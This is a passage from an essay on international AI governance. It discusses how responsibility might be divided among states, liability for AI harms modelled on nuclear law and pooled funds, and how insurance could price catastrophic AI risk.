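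The climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which states that have contributed more and can do more have greater duties, is an obvious model. It would divide countries more sharply in AI, because every country emits greenhouse gases but very few have companies that train the most capable models. Those few are also among the richest, so contribution, benefit and capacity would all place the most responsibility on much the same states, with the United States and China first. These states would have to supervise developers and pay for most safety research. A country without such developers might owe little more than honest reporting of accidents and a promise not to shelter companies trying to escape the rules.

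It is hard to say what the other countries should receive in return. In the climate negotiations, poorer countries could reasonably ask for clean technology, because using it reduces the danger. Giving every country the means to train the most capable AI models would increase the danger, because more developers might make a fatal mistake. Poorer countries have a strong claim to share in the medical and economic uses of AI, and to a say in how much risk others may impose on them. Neither claim requires them to build the most capable models themselves. But if they hear this from the countries leading AI development, they will suspect an excuse for keeping the profits, and that suspicion will be reasonable unless those countries accept limits too.

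### Paying for harm afterwards

Some harms from AI can be addressed without a theory of shared responsibility. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The case involved one victim, one false statement and one company, so a court could ask whether the statement damaged his reputation and whether OpenAI should have prevented it, as it would with a newspaper. The claim never went ahead, and it raised difficult questions about which country's law applied, but nobody would have needed to examine the responsibility of chipmakers or ChatGPT's other users.

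In her next, less simple case, a company in South-East Asia takes a model that an American company has released for anyone to use, and turns it into a chatbot for medical advice. If the chatbot gives patients false information, the local company is the obvious one to sue. Whether the American company is also liable is unsettled, and patients may have no practical way to sue it. The most extreme cases are disasters such as an AI system starting or escalating a war, which would cause more harm than any single state could compensate.

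Tran looks for models in other fields where one accident can injure people in several countries. One model is strict liability, and another is liability channelling, under which the law names in advance a single party whom victims can claim from. Nuclear law commonly combines the two by making the operator of a power station liable for an accident, whoever made the mistake. A third model is a pooled fund. In the United States, if the damage from a reactor accident exceeds the operator's insurance, all the other reactor operators have to contribute.

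A pool of this kind would improve on ordinary liability by giving firms a reason to inspect one another. The firm worth $10 billion that risks causing a $1 trillion disaster could pay only a hundredth of the damage alone, while ten such firms in a pool could pay a tenth. The reckless firm still can't lose more than its $10 billion, so the pool gives it no new reason to be careful. But the other nine now stand to lose $90 billion because of it. If a government made membership a condition of doing business, they could demand proper testing before they let it in.

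Insurance premiums could reward care more directly. Suppose insurers agreed to cover $100 billion of losses and took the Delphi panel's figure of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities as the chance of having to pay the full amount within five years. The expected cost would be $21.5 billion, or $4.3 billion a year. At 12%, the panel's figure with pragmatic measures, it would be $2.4 billion a year, so developers could together save nearly $2 billion a year by taking those measures. But the probabilities are hard to estimate. Insurers price car insurance using data from millions of accidents, and they have no record of AI catastrophes. An insurer who trusted the forecasting tournaments more than the panel might charge a small fraction of these sums.

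Tran makes no definite proposal, and she doubts that rival states will agree on binding terms during an arms race. She also asks why the public should cover losses that private AI companies cannot pay. Governments compensate people whom vaccines injure because vaccination protects everyone, and nuclear power provides electricity that a country may badly need. It is less clear that a race between AI developers benefits the public as much. A government that agreed to cover the largest losses could fairly charge the developers for doing so, or ask for a share of their profits.
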